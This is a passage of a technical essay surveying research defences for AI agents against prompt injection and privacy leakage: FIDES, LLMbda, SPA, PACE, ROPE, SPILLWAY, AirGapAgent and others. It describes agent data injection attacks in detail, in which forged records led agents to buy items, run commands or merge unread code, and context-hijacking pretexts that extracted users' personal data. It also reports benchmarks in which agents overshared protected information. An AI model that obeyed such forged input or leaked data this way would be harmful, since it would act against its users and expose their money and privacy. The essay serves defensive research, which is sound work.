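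Garby and colleagues, who found the gaps in CaMeL's interpreter, object that such exceptions are hard to audit, because a reviewer who sees that the harness let a small value through can't tell an intended exception from a leak. They add that the FIDES evaluation never used the exception. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so their results don't measure how well these answers withstand an attacker.

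Longer answers can mislead more directly. If a user asks the agent to summarize several emails and send the summary to a colleague, one of the emails could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The planner would send it without seeing that it was empty.

### The guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that their tracker can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of all the data the tools can read and change. Write d₁ =_L d₂ if their public parts are identical. Let g be the combined effect of the tool calls in one particular run. Explicit secrecy requires that:

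if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

This means that repeating the same tool calls with different secrets would give the same public results. If the balance is €1,900 in d₁ and €1,000 in d₂, a message telling the landlord that the rent is on its way reads the same in both cases. Explicit secrecy rules out a message that quotes the balance, because its text would differ between the two.

The definition of explicit secrecy keeps the sequence of tool calls fixed, so it doesn't rule out leaks through the choice of calls. If an assistant writes to the landlord only when the balance is too low for the rent, the landlord learns something about the balance just from receiving a message. Explicit secrecy permits this because a sufficient balance and an insufficient one lead to different tool calls.

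A stronger property, noninterference, requires that secrets have no effect on what outsiders see, including through the choice of tool calls. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because enforcing it would essentially require blocking every call with a publicly visible effect once the agent could have read a secret. Their guarantee also does not cover information revealed by timing or the size of network messages. It assumes that the model is deterministic and depends on someone assigning the labels correctly.

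### Results on AgentDojo

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, paired with a standard attack. With policy checks on and GPT-4o as the model, no attack succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, but the team examined them and rejected all three. In one kind of misjudged case, the benchmark counts a tool call that the policy blocked. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against an ordinary agent, so the variables alone stopped most attacks.

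The next table gives utility without an attack. Each cell lists the figure for GPT-4o first, then the figure for o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% / 70.0% | 37.0% / 48.0% | 59.0% / 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% / 82.0% | 73.0% / 75.0% | 41.0% / 68.0% |
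| Banking | 98.8% / 96.2% | 37.5% / 37.5% | 52.5% / 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% / 87.6% | 20.0% / 17.1% | 47.6% / 54.3% |

Averaged over the four types, FIDES with o1 had a completion rate 16 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent under the same checks, but 23 points lower than an unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", which fits the 6.3-point loss they measured with the checks off better than the 23-point loss with the checks on.

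Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks have the agent read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names, which o1 did less often.

Hiding text can also lead the planner to guess. Labels can be used to check that a decision didn't depend on untrusted text, but not that it was sensible. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, but the amounts were visible. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

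The zero attack rate is weaker evidence for the rent assistant than it seems. The team labelled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were certain to cover every place where an attack could enter. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use. The policy for sending money also checked only the integrity of the call and ignored its arguments. Under that policy, the assistant would send money to a thief's account if the account number arrived in a variable, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

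In May, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The documentation lists a third confidentiality label, user-identity, alongside public and private. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* discusses prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, and on MCP. One scenario is the GitHub attack from Willison's example, in which a stranger's public issue asks for information from a private repository. If the harness labels the private files as secret, it can refuse to post their contents in a public comment, however the stranger words the issue.

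### NeuroTaint: influence without copied text

An email can change what an agent does even if none of the email's text appears in the result. Suppose an email causes the agent to send a bank statement to an accountant in the user's address book. The outgoing message would contain the statement and the accountant's address, but nothing from the email.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for this kind of influence after a run has finished. NeuroTaint builds a graph of the agent's steps, including anything stored in memory and retrieved in a later session. For each sensitive tool call, it checks for text copied or paraphrased from an untrusted source. If it finds none, it has a language model compare the original history with a version in which a neutral placeholder replaces the suspect text. If the model judges that the agent wouldn't have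 made the same call, NeuroTaint reports that the text influenced it.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios. Untrusted text influenced a sensitive call in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. Their FIDES baseline found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. On the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and the baseline 0.522.

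The comparison is probably unfair to FIDES. Costa and colleagues' design gives a tool call the label of everything in the planner's context, so a call prompted by an untrusted email would be untrusted even if it copied nothing from the email. The baseline mostly looked for known paths from one tool to another, and it found only 17 of 40 influences of this kind. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it wasn't working properly there. The criticism about false alarms is more credible, because a tracker that marks everything the model writes after reading an email as untrusted will often be wrong about what the email influenced.

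FIDES can block a payment before it is made, while NeuroTaint can help explain one afterwards. NeuroTaint's output also depends on a model that reads the attacker's text, and Cai and colleagues don't claim that its confidence scores are calibrated probabilities.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what influences an action and what supports it in their survey of provenance research, *From Agent Traces to Trust*. For example, a false note in an agent's memory may cause an action without giving a good reason for it. They also advise readers to give less weight to conclusions in this area, because much of the work, including the FIDES and NeuroTaint papers, had not passed peer review when they wrote the survey.

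### LLMbda: a calculus for checking agents

Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, partly to close the gap that explicit secrecy leaves. Every value in a LLMbda program has a label. The conversation with the model also has a label, which covers every message sent so far. A program can clear the conversation, or fork it by making a temporary copy and discarding the copy after use.

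A program that pays the rent could fork the conversation, have the model read the landlord's email in the copy, and return only the amount and account number. Both values would keep their untrusted labels. The main conversation would never contain the email, so its label wouldn't rise. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, whereas in LLMbda the programmer writes it where the task needs it.

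The researchers proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The theorem is stated in terms of probabilities because a language model's output is partly random. Changing a secret does not change the probability of any public result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. This would rule out the message that tells a landlord the balance is low, which the FIDES guarantee permits. The FIDES guarantee also covers only one particular agent loop.

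Real programs need exceptions, and LLMbda makes them visible in the code. If the user confirms the landlord's new account number, the program can mark it as trusted with a command called `endorse`. A reviewer can search for that command and check each use. Garby and colleagues also proved that raising a value's integrity this way doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

They checked the proofs by computer. The software they verified is the harness that runs the agent, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a separate implementation matching the theory. The agent in their banking test, described earlier, was written in this language.

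### SPA: the same label on Monday and Tuesday

Labels are of little use if they disappear when a session ends. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch and remember an invoice, then on Tuesday to pay yesterday's invoice. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, a harness that has not recorded where the invoice came from may treat the number as the agent's own knowledge. The same can happen when a harness summarises a long session without labelling the summary.

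SPA stores Monday's invoice together with its label. On Tuesday, the planner writes a complete plan from only a description, such as the fact that an invoice exists, without seeing the contents or the label. Software then works out the labels through the whole plan, including its branches, and rejects the plan if any step would break a policy. If the plan passes, the harness retrieves the invoice and carries out the steps exactly as written. The planner gets no second attempt after a rejection, so an attacker can't use the error messages to steer it towards a plan that passes.

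Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own extended version, in which tasks span several requests. A standard attack succeeded in 0.0% of cases on the original and 0.2% on the extended version. But turning on the label checks lowered utility from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended version.

Most of the loss came from plans, such as paying an invoice, that passed an outsider's data to an action that required trusted input. Memory caused less of it, since later requests still retrieved the stored item they needed in 89.9% of cases with the checks on. SPA checks the data going into an action, which the FIDES team's payment policy did not, and this may explain some of the difference in utility between the two systems.

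### PACE: provenance and permission

A label shows where an account number came from, but not whether the user wanted the payment. PACE, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), checks both just before each tool call. The provenance check traces whether untrusted or secret data could have led to an unsafe action, and proposes a way to prevent that influence, often by blocking the call. The permission check compares the action's effects with what the user's request authorised, including the purpose, the arguments, a budget and an expiry date. Only the user's authenticated request can grant permission, so the model's output cannot extend it.

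Across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Its completion rate on ordinary tasks was at most three percentage points below an undefended agent's, a much smaller drop than SPA's.

However, Li and colleagues didn't test the version that their formal guarantee covers. In the version they tested, PACE could restore a call that the provenance check had flagged for blocking, if the call had permission. They also tried a small adaptive attack against 30 targets outside the user's authorisation, and none of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, an attack with a true success rate of about 9.5% would still fail all 30 times in one test out of twenty.

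When Li and colleagues removed parts of PACE one at a time, they found that most of the added security came from the permission check, so a developer with limited time might start with that check. But permission to pay the rent is hard to define, because "pay this month's rent" doesn't specify the amount or the account. Unless the developer supplies a spending limit and a list of known payees, the harness has to get those details from the email it is supposed to be checking.

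## Agent data injection: outside text mistaken for trusted records

An email reaches the rent assistant as one tool result with several fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address and a message number, while the sender writes the subject and body. The assistant relies on the sender's address to tell the landlord from a stranger. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can mistake part of the body for something the mail service recorded, and calls an attack that exploits this mistake agent data injection. Separating instructions from data doesn't stop the attack, because the model already treats the attacker's text as data.

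### Two levels of trust in one tool result

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the amount in the landlord's latest email. A stranger sends an email whose body contains text formatted like a second email from the landlord's address. The mail tool returns one email, but the model may see two and take the account number from the false one. The assistant is still doing what the user asked, and the stranger's email contains no instructions for a filter to detect.

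Choi and colleagues describe the model as a function of its instructions, I, and its data. They divide the data into D_T, which the tool or the harness produced, and D_U, which outsiders can write. The attacker embeds some text, D_A, in D_U, and the symbol ‖ stands for this embedding. In ordinary instruction injection, the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker's text had been part of the instructions:

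LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, it produces almost the same output as if the tool had written that text:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker's text enters the context in the same place both times. "Trusted" here means only that the tool recorded a value faithfully, so a thief's real address in the sender field counts as trusted.

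The harness separates fields with punctuation, which an outsider can imitate. Programmers protect ordinary software by marking an outsider's punctuation as plain text, which is called escaping. A language model only estimates where fields begin and end, so a rough imitation can be enough to mislead it, and the attacks worked even when software had escaped the outsider's punctuation.

The attacker needs to know the agent's format. Keeping it secret is a weak defence, since anyone can read the code of an open-source agent or watch what a local one receives. Formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to learn, but the researchers got models to reveal those too.

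### Three demonstrations on real agents

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of attack:

- **Wrong click:** A planted product review made Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser press a button the user hadn't chosen, such as "Buy Now", when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews.
- **Forged author:** A stranger's comment on a software bug passed as the project maintainer's, and the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran the command it recommended.
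- **Invented check:** The description of a proposed code change contained a false record of the agent inspecting the code, and the same three coding agents merged code they had never read.

Several of these agents asked for approval before acting, but their requests gave the user little help in judging the action. Claude in Chrome asked to click but didn't say on what. The coding agents based their explanations on the model's mistaken beliefs, for example that a maintainer had suggested the command.

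*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a better confirmation prompt for browser agents. Software reads the destination, recipient, amount and button name from the page element the agent is about to use, and ignores the model's description of it. In the shopping case, the user would see that the agent was about to press "Buy Now".

An accurate description of the action wouldn't reveal that the check was invented, because the user did ask the agent to merge the code if it looked good. But the harness logs which tools it has run, so it could block any merge until the log shows that the agent fetched the code.

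### Six models and two remedies

To measure how often models make this mistake, Choi and colleagues wrote 157 test cases with questions about tool results, such as who wrote the first comment. They tested six models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The tool results were either JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field, or web pages in the simplified form that a browser agent reads.

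The table gives the range across the six models.

| Defence | Attack success on JSON | Utility on JSON | Attack success on web pages | Utility on web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Random names, attacker doesn't guess | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Random names, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60.0–100% | 97.8–100% |
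| Punctuation stripped from untrusted fields | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

With no defence, both GPT models accepted every fake button, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each accepted a third of them. All the web-page percentages without a defence are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attacks per model, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

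The random names work by making the format unpredictable. For JSON, the harness adds a six-character tag to each field's name and tells the model to trust only fields with that tag. If the tag uses lower-case letters and digits, an attacker has about a 1 in 2.2 billion (36^6) chance of guessing it. For web pages, a random identifier replaces each element's number. ChatGPT Atlas already used random identifiers, and the click attack failed on it. The vulnerable agents numbered elements in order, so an attacker could work out which number belonged to the purchase button.

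The tag resembles the random marker that Hines and colleagues proposed for spotlighting, but it marks the fields the model should trust rather than the text it should distrust. On JSON, four of the six models lost at most one percentage point of utility with the tag, while Opus 4.5 lost seven points and Sonnet 4.5 lost five.

When an attacker correctly guessed a web page's random identifiers, attacks on four of the models succeeded more often than with no defence, and attacks on the two GPT models still succeeded every time. An agent should therefore generate new identifiers each time it reads a page and keep them out of anything the page's owner can see. On JSON, a correct guess made almost no difference. This suggests that the tag's secrecy wasn't the only protection there, and the added warning to the model may have helped.

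Stripping punctuation reduces the agent's utility more. Many characters can be mistaken for a boundary, so the filter has to remove a wide range of them, including ones that legitimate text needs. This breaks links and file paths, for example. If the landlord's email linked to an invoice, the rent assistant might be unable to open it. GPT-5.2's utility on JSON fell from 84.8% to 67.9%.

### Tests against agent defences

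These questions tested only whether a model misreads a record. To test what an agent then does, Choi and colleagues added 108 data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on agents using GPT-5.2. They compared the results with the benchmark's 935 existing instruction attacks, which succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence and between 0.0% and 0.7% across all setups.

| Defence | How it works | Success of agent data injection |
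| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | Relies on GPT-5.2's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable tag to each name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | Hides outside text from the planner | 25.0% |
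| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks values and checks policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls and their arguments by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence between values | 0% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected about a third of the instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks. AlignmentCheck asked for human review in 14 cases, but in 13 of them the reason it gave would have sent the reviewer looking for the wrong problem. This weakness is hard to avoid in a check that compares actions with the user's request, because agent data injection leaves the task unchanged.

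The sharp contrast between the two kinds of attack is probably overstated. AgentDojo's instruction attacks are fixed, and developers have had since 2024 to train their models against similar ones, while Choi and colleagues' attacks were new. Training on forged records might lower the new attacks' success rate, as the researchers suggest, but a model that receives only text can't reliably distinguish a genuine record from a perfect copy.

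*SPIDES* (2026), a study of browser agents, reports a similar split. One of the defences it tested, UCM, blocked instruction attacks, but attacks that changed the agent's data succeeded in 43.3% to 63.3% of cases, depending on the model. The study included only six scenarios of that kind.

Random field names worked less well in the agents than in the earlier test because many tasks use a whole list. If the user asks for the total of this month's payments, the agent may include a forged payment even though its fields have the wrong tag. When the agent had to find one specific field, the tag stopped the attack.

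CaMeL's planner never reads outside text, but its quarantined model does, and forged records caused that model to extract the wrong values. When CaMeL ran without policies, a quarter of the attacks succeeded. By contrast, no attack that changed only the data succeeded in the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

The policies should have caught these values, but in the normal version they rarely did. Choi and colleagues found that values lost their labels when the quarantined model extracted them from a tool result. They concluded this was a bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% therefore reflects the faulty implementation more than CaMeL's design.

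The strict version stopped all 108 attacks, but utility fell to 36.5%, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Utility was 83.3% with random field names and 81.4% with Progent. Someone also has to write the policies, and the researchers expect complete ones to be much harder to define outside a benchmark. Even within the benchmark, they had to extend CaMeL's own policies to cover unsafe data in the agent's final answer.

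FIDES wasn't among the defences tested. An account number from a forged record would keep the untrusted label of the email body containing it, so FIDES would block the payment if its policy checked the number's label.

### Reading the fields before the model does

The harness loses the boundaries between fields when it turns a tool's result into text. Two newer systems use these boundaries before that happens.

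*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) labels each entry in a tool result with the tool that returned it and the identity the platform attached to it. The labelling software never reads the entry's text, so an email that claims to be from the landlord does not change its label. A model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive value. Before a payment, ordinary software checks that the account number appears in one of those sources.

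Files and web pages usually have no internal boundaries that the platform can verify. In those cases, ROPE treats the whole text as untrusted, even if the user named the file. ROPE lowered the success rate of a standard instruction attack from 49.6% to 0.3% with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. It also lowered utility without an attack from 46.7% to 36.7%.

ROPE's guarantee holds only if the platform's identities are genuine and the list of sensitive values is complete. Even then, an attacker could steer the agent towards the wrong value from an accepted source, such as an old account number in one of the landlord's real emails.

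*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses a harness that builds a list of identities, such as senders and payment recipients, from the tools' own fields before the model receives any text. This avoids ROPE's separate decision for each request. If the model proposes sending something to a recipient found only in the body of an email, the harness normally blocks it. A forged sender never gets onto the list because the tool never returned it as a sender.

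On AgentDojo, none of 2,847 standard instruction attacks redirected an action to an attacker. The defended agents' average utility without an attack was 52.2%, compared with 54.0% for the undefended agents. The three models were small or fairly old. Lim and colleagues cite agent data injection but didn't test it. Their check also covers only where an action goes. It would allow a merge based on an invented check, because the user named the code change to be merged.

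Paying rent is an awkward case for SPILLWAY because the account number is often in the body. A second model can overrule some refusals, and in one test it approved an attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. A filter that deletes suspicious text prevented this by removing the accounts in that text before the second model could see them. But the filter also deletes claims that a payee's account has changed, so a landlord who really had changed banks would need to tell the tenant some other way.

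Both systems need someone to specify which fields and arguments matter in each new set of tools. *PIPES* (2026) instead gives a model a profile of what each field may contain and which sources may override others. That model reads the raw tool result, so it too might accept a forged record as real.

Even if an agent never misread a field, a correctly labelled body could still mislead it. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define a separate requirement for this, called judgment integrity. If q is the user's request, d the data and δ an irrelevant addition to the data, the agent's decision J should stay the same:

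J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

For example, empty praise in a product review shouldn't change which product the agent recommends. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as giving no protection to this kind of judgement, but as fully protecting the choice of actions and the flow of data. The full-protection rating fits CaMeL's strict version better than the normal version that Choi and colleagues ran.

### Vendors' responses and newer models

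Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to all the affected vendors. Choi later told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the study appeared in July. The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

Choi writes in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on his laboratory's website, that the click attack still works on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. He gives no success rate, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5. The low success rates that developers report for indirect injection are weak evidence that models resist agent data injection, unless the developers' tests included forged records.

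A browser agent's developer could adopt random identifiers like those in Atlas without retraining the model. The forged-author attack is harder to prevent because coding agents sometimes receive comments as plain text, which has no field names to randomise. GitHub's command-line tool can return comments as JSON, so a harness could request that format and add the tags before the model reads the comments.

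## AirGapAgent: giving the agent only what the task needs

AirGapAgent, a research design from Google, limits what an agent knows about its user, whereas most of the defences so far limit what an outsider's text can make the agent do. Suppose the rent assistant has to arrange a flat viewing, and the letting agency asks for the user's phone number, salary and medical history. If the assistant has only the phone number, it can't disclose the other two, whatever the agency writes, so the user doesn't have to rely on it to refuse correctly every time.

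### When a disclosure is appropriate

The designers needed a way to say which facts a task requires. A list of secret data types won't do, because a medical history belongs in a message to a doctor and doesn't belong in one to a letting agency. They turned to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information and describes each flow by five parameters:

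- the sender, such as the user's assistant;
- the recipient, such as the letting agency;
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
- the type of information, such as a salary;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms of the flow, for example that the agency uses the figure only to check whether the user can afford the flat.

A flow violates privacy if it breaks the norms of its setting, and changing one parameter can be enough. If the agency passed the salary to an insurer, or the assistant sent a flatmate's salary by mistake, the flow would be improper even though the type of information would be the same.

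In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) simplify the theory considerably. They leave the analysis of real social norms to others and give the agent a one-sentence directive, usually to share what is necessary to achieve the goal. The user's task and the third party's question together represent the setting.

### A filter that runs before the conversation

An ordinary agent that uses the context of each question to decide what to share is vulnerable to what the researchers call context hijacking. Nearly every fact is appropriate to share in some situation, so a hostile third party only has to convince the model that it is in that situation. In one demonstration, an agent booking a restaurant table revealed the user's age after the other side claimed that an alien invasion made this necessary. A language model can generate more plausible pretexts automatically.

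AirGapAgent uses two models to prevent this:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant.
2. A minimiser reads the task and the user's data, and selects the fields the task needs.
3. A conversational model receives only those fields and talks to the third party.
4. If the third party asks for something else, the agent can refuse or put the request to the user.

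With t for the task, U for all the user's data and q for the third party's question, the design is:

U_min = minimiser(t, U)

answer = conversational model(q, t, U_min)

The question q doesn't appear in the first line, so nothing the third party writes can change what the minimiser selects. A false story can still convince the conversational model, but the third party can extract at most U_min. The same ordering protects CaMeL's planner, since both designs make the important decision before any outside text arrives.

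Minimisation protects only confidentiality. To steal the rent, an attacker needs the assistant to accept a false account number. The landlord's account number is one of the few details a minimiser has to let through, because the assistant needs it to pay the rent.

### Twenty invented people and eight tasks

To test the design, the researchers had Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, invent profiles of 20 people. Each profile had 26 fields covering basic details, health and lifestyle. The researchers wrote eight tasks, among them booking a table, answering a recruiter's questions and getting film recommendations. For each of the 208 combinations of field and task, Gemini Ultra labelled the field as appropriate or inappropriate to share. Six fields, including ethnicity and social security number, were labelled inappropriate for every task.

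The third party then asked for one field at a time, either plainly or with a hijacking pretext. Utility is the share of appropriate questions the agent answered correctly, and privacy is the share of inappropriate questions on which it revealed nothing. The table covers an easier subset of 20 fields and six tasks, with multiple-choice answers. Arrows show the change from plain questions to hijacking ones.

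| Model | Privacy, ordinary agent | Privacy, AirGapAgent | Utility on plain questions, ordinary agent | Utility on plain questions, AirGapAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% → 45.2% | 97.2% → 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% → 37.6% | 97.6% → 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% → 31.4% | 97.0% → 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% → 34.8% | 95.7% → 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

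These models are long out of date, but the pattern in the table follows from the design. Under the scoring rule, AirGapAgent could fail a privacy question only if the minimiser had passed the field on. With plain questions, the conversational model still refused to reveal some of the fields it had been passed. Hijacking removed that protection, so the figures after the arrows mostly measure how often the minimiser was right. GPT-4 lost ten points because its minimiser let more fields through.

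Utility falls for the same reason. When the minimiser drops a field that the task needs, the conversational model can't answer a legitimate question about it.

Across all 26 fields and eight tasks, hijacking lowered the ordinary agent's privacy from 88.5% to 33.1% with Gemini Ultra, and AirGapAgent's from 96.8% to 93.2%. When the agent had to answer in its own words, AirGapAgent's privacy under hijacking was 84.2%. Some of that loss probably isn't leakage. The minimiser withheld pet ownership every time, yet the agent's open-ended score for that field was 30%, because answers were scored on whether the agent refused, and it often wrote something else. Some answers may have been good guesses, though, since an email address can reveal a name and a gender.

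Bagdasarian and colleagues found a larger weakness when they made the task vague. When they told the agent only the general domain, such as "recommendations", average privacy fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without hijacking. For film recommendations, it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. A request like "help me with the flat" is probably too vague to filter by, unlike "pay this month's rent".

The labels may also be unreliable. Gemini Ultra labeled holiday preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview. Its stated reason was that an employer needs certainty when planning shifts. The same model also ran the best-scoring agent, which biases the results in that agent's favor. The researchers checked the labels by hand and found that other models largely agreed with them, but they didn't ask real users.

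### Current agents still overshare

Although models have improved a great deal since 2024, two benchmarks from October 2026 suggest that current agents often fail to leave out irrelevant personal data on their own, even when nobody is trying to trick them.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running GPT-6 Astra includes the candidate's background check in its message to the hiring manager. Every task could be done without the protected information. The agents completed 93.8% to 99.3% of the tasks, but the share in which they disclosed something they shouldn't have ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent toolkit.

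These rates overstate how often agents would leak in ordinary office work, because the researchers worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different harness, OpenClaw, so the software around the model matters too. Running each task five times raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

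The agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit card details. One would expect this pattern if models recognise sensitive types of data but pay too little attention to the recipient and the purpose. Contextual integrity requires considering all five parameters, and a booking reference can do real harm if it reaches the wrong person.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested longer assignments, using 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails, notes and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Without a defence, six models passed 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks on privacy, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of complete sequences. Most of that gap arises because the chance of a leak accumulates over a sequence. If failures were independent, an agent that passes 89.5% of tasks would complete six without a leak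 about 51% of the time, and one that passes 68.1% would do so about 10% of the time.

Adding privacy instructions to the prompt changed the step pass rate by at most 3.2 points. The researchers' system, also called PrivacyFlow, makes a separate plan before acting. It works out where each piece of data came from and what the recipient already knows or could infer, then shares less, blocks the action or asks the user. This raised the share of clean sequences by 22 to 55 points.

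The step about inference addresses indirect leaks that a filter on fields can miss. For example, an agent could leave a colleague's illness out of a message but mention enough hospital appointments for the recipient to work it out.

Neither study tested AirGapAgent, and PrivacyFlow's main test included no attackers. The studies show that capable agents still need some form of minimisation, but they don't show how well AirGapAgent's 2024 design would work with current models.

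### Deleting the request once it has done its job

AirGapAgent filters data before a model reads it, while the context-minimisation pattern, described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, deletes text after a model has read it and keeps only what the next step needs. In the car-dealer example from the first section, a malicious customer might slip a demand for a discount into a request for a quote. The harness deletes the request once the model has turned it into a database query.

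The customer's words can then affect the quote only through the query, so the query's format determines how much influence they have. Suppose the query consists of one of 40 car models, one of ten colours and one of five payment plans. The customer can then choose among 2,000 queries, none of which contains a discount. If the query also has a free-text search field and stays in the context, the customer's wording can reach the model again through that field when it writes the quote.

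Two medical examples show how this works with other formats. The first is a chatbot that answers questions from medication leaflets. The leaflets are trustworthy, but a user could try to make the chatbot break the strict rules drug companies face about what it may say. With this pattern, the model only finds the relevant passages, and the harness displays them. The user can't add text to the leaflet, but can still manipulate the search so that a warning doesn't appear.

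The second chatbot passes a patient's symptoms to a medical database or a doctor, then explains the diagnosis. The harness deletes the patient's message after the model has summarised the symptoms, but the free-text summary can still contain an instruction. A doctor who reads the summary might notice the instruction, unless the patient has hidden it in characters that people can't see. The harness could delete the summary as well, or the developer could replace the summary with a form that has no free-text answers.

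| What the harness keeps | What a hostile request can still do | What an honest user loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A car query with fixed fields | Choose which offers appear | Wishes that don't fit a field |
| Passages from a leaflet | Keep a warning out of the selection | A direct answer to the question |
| A free-text summary of symptoms, with the diagnosis | Carry an instruction into the explanation | Details missing from the summary |
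| The diagnosis alone | Distort the symptoms behind the diagnosis | An explanation that refers to what the patient said |
| A symptom form with fixed answers, with the diagnosis | Report false symptoms | Symptoms the form doesn't list |

A smaller and more rigid format limits what an attacker can do, but every version leaves the attacker some influence over the result. False symptoms are no new danger, because a patient can lie to a doctor too. The remaining influence matters more in other cases, such as when a false account number fits CaMeL's form for the rent details.

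The pattern also suits only some jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it in three of their ten case studies, all chatbots that answer questions. An agent that needs the original wording later, for example to check a contract clause, can't delete it.

### The minimiser has to see everything

To decide what the task needs, something has to look at all the data. This creates two risks that AirGapAgent's experiment didn't cover.

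The first is ordinary privacy. If the minimiser runs on another company's servers, that company receives all the user's data, including what the minimiser is meant to withhold from others. A small model on the user's own computer would avoid this. *Minim* (2026) describes a local filter of this kind for web pages. It kept 12% of a page's elements, while general models prompted to do the same job kept about 26% to 35%. It also leaked less and retained nearly as much of what the task needed. The job is narrow enough that a specialised model may do it better than a large general one.

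The second risk is injection. AirGapAgent assumes that the user's data is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a profile the user filled in. But an inbox contains text from strangers, one of whom could send an email telling the minimiser to select the user's bank statements. A safer minimiser would select items using only field names, folder names or verified senders, and ordinary software would then copy the contents. That works well for structured records but poorly for an email whose relevance depends on its body.

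Filtering what goes to the third party also does little to protect copies of the data inside the system. *AgentLeak* (2026) treats shared memory and messages between agents as separate leakage channels, and notes that current frameworks don't protect them by default. A developer who splits a task among several agents would need to minimise what each one receives.

### When the task needs a missing fact

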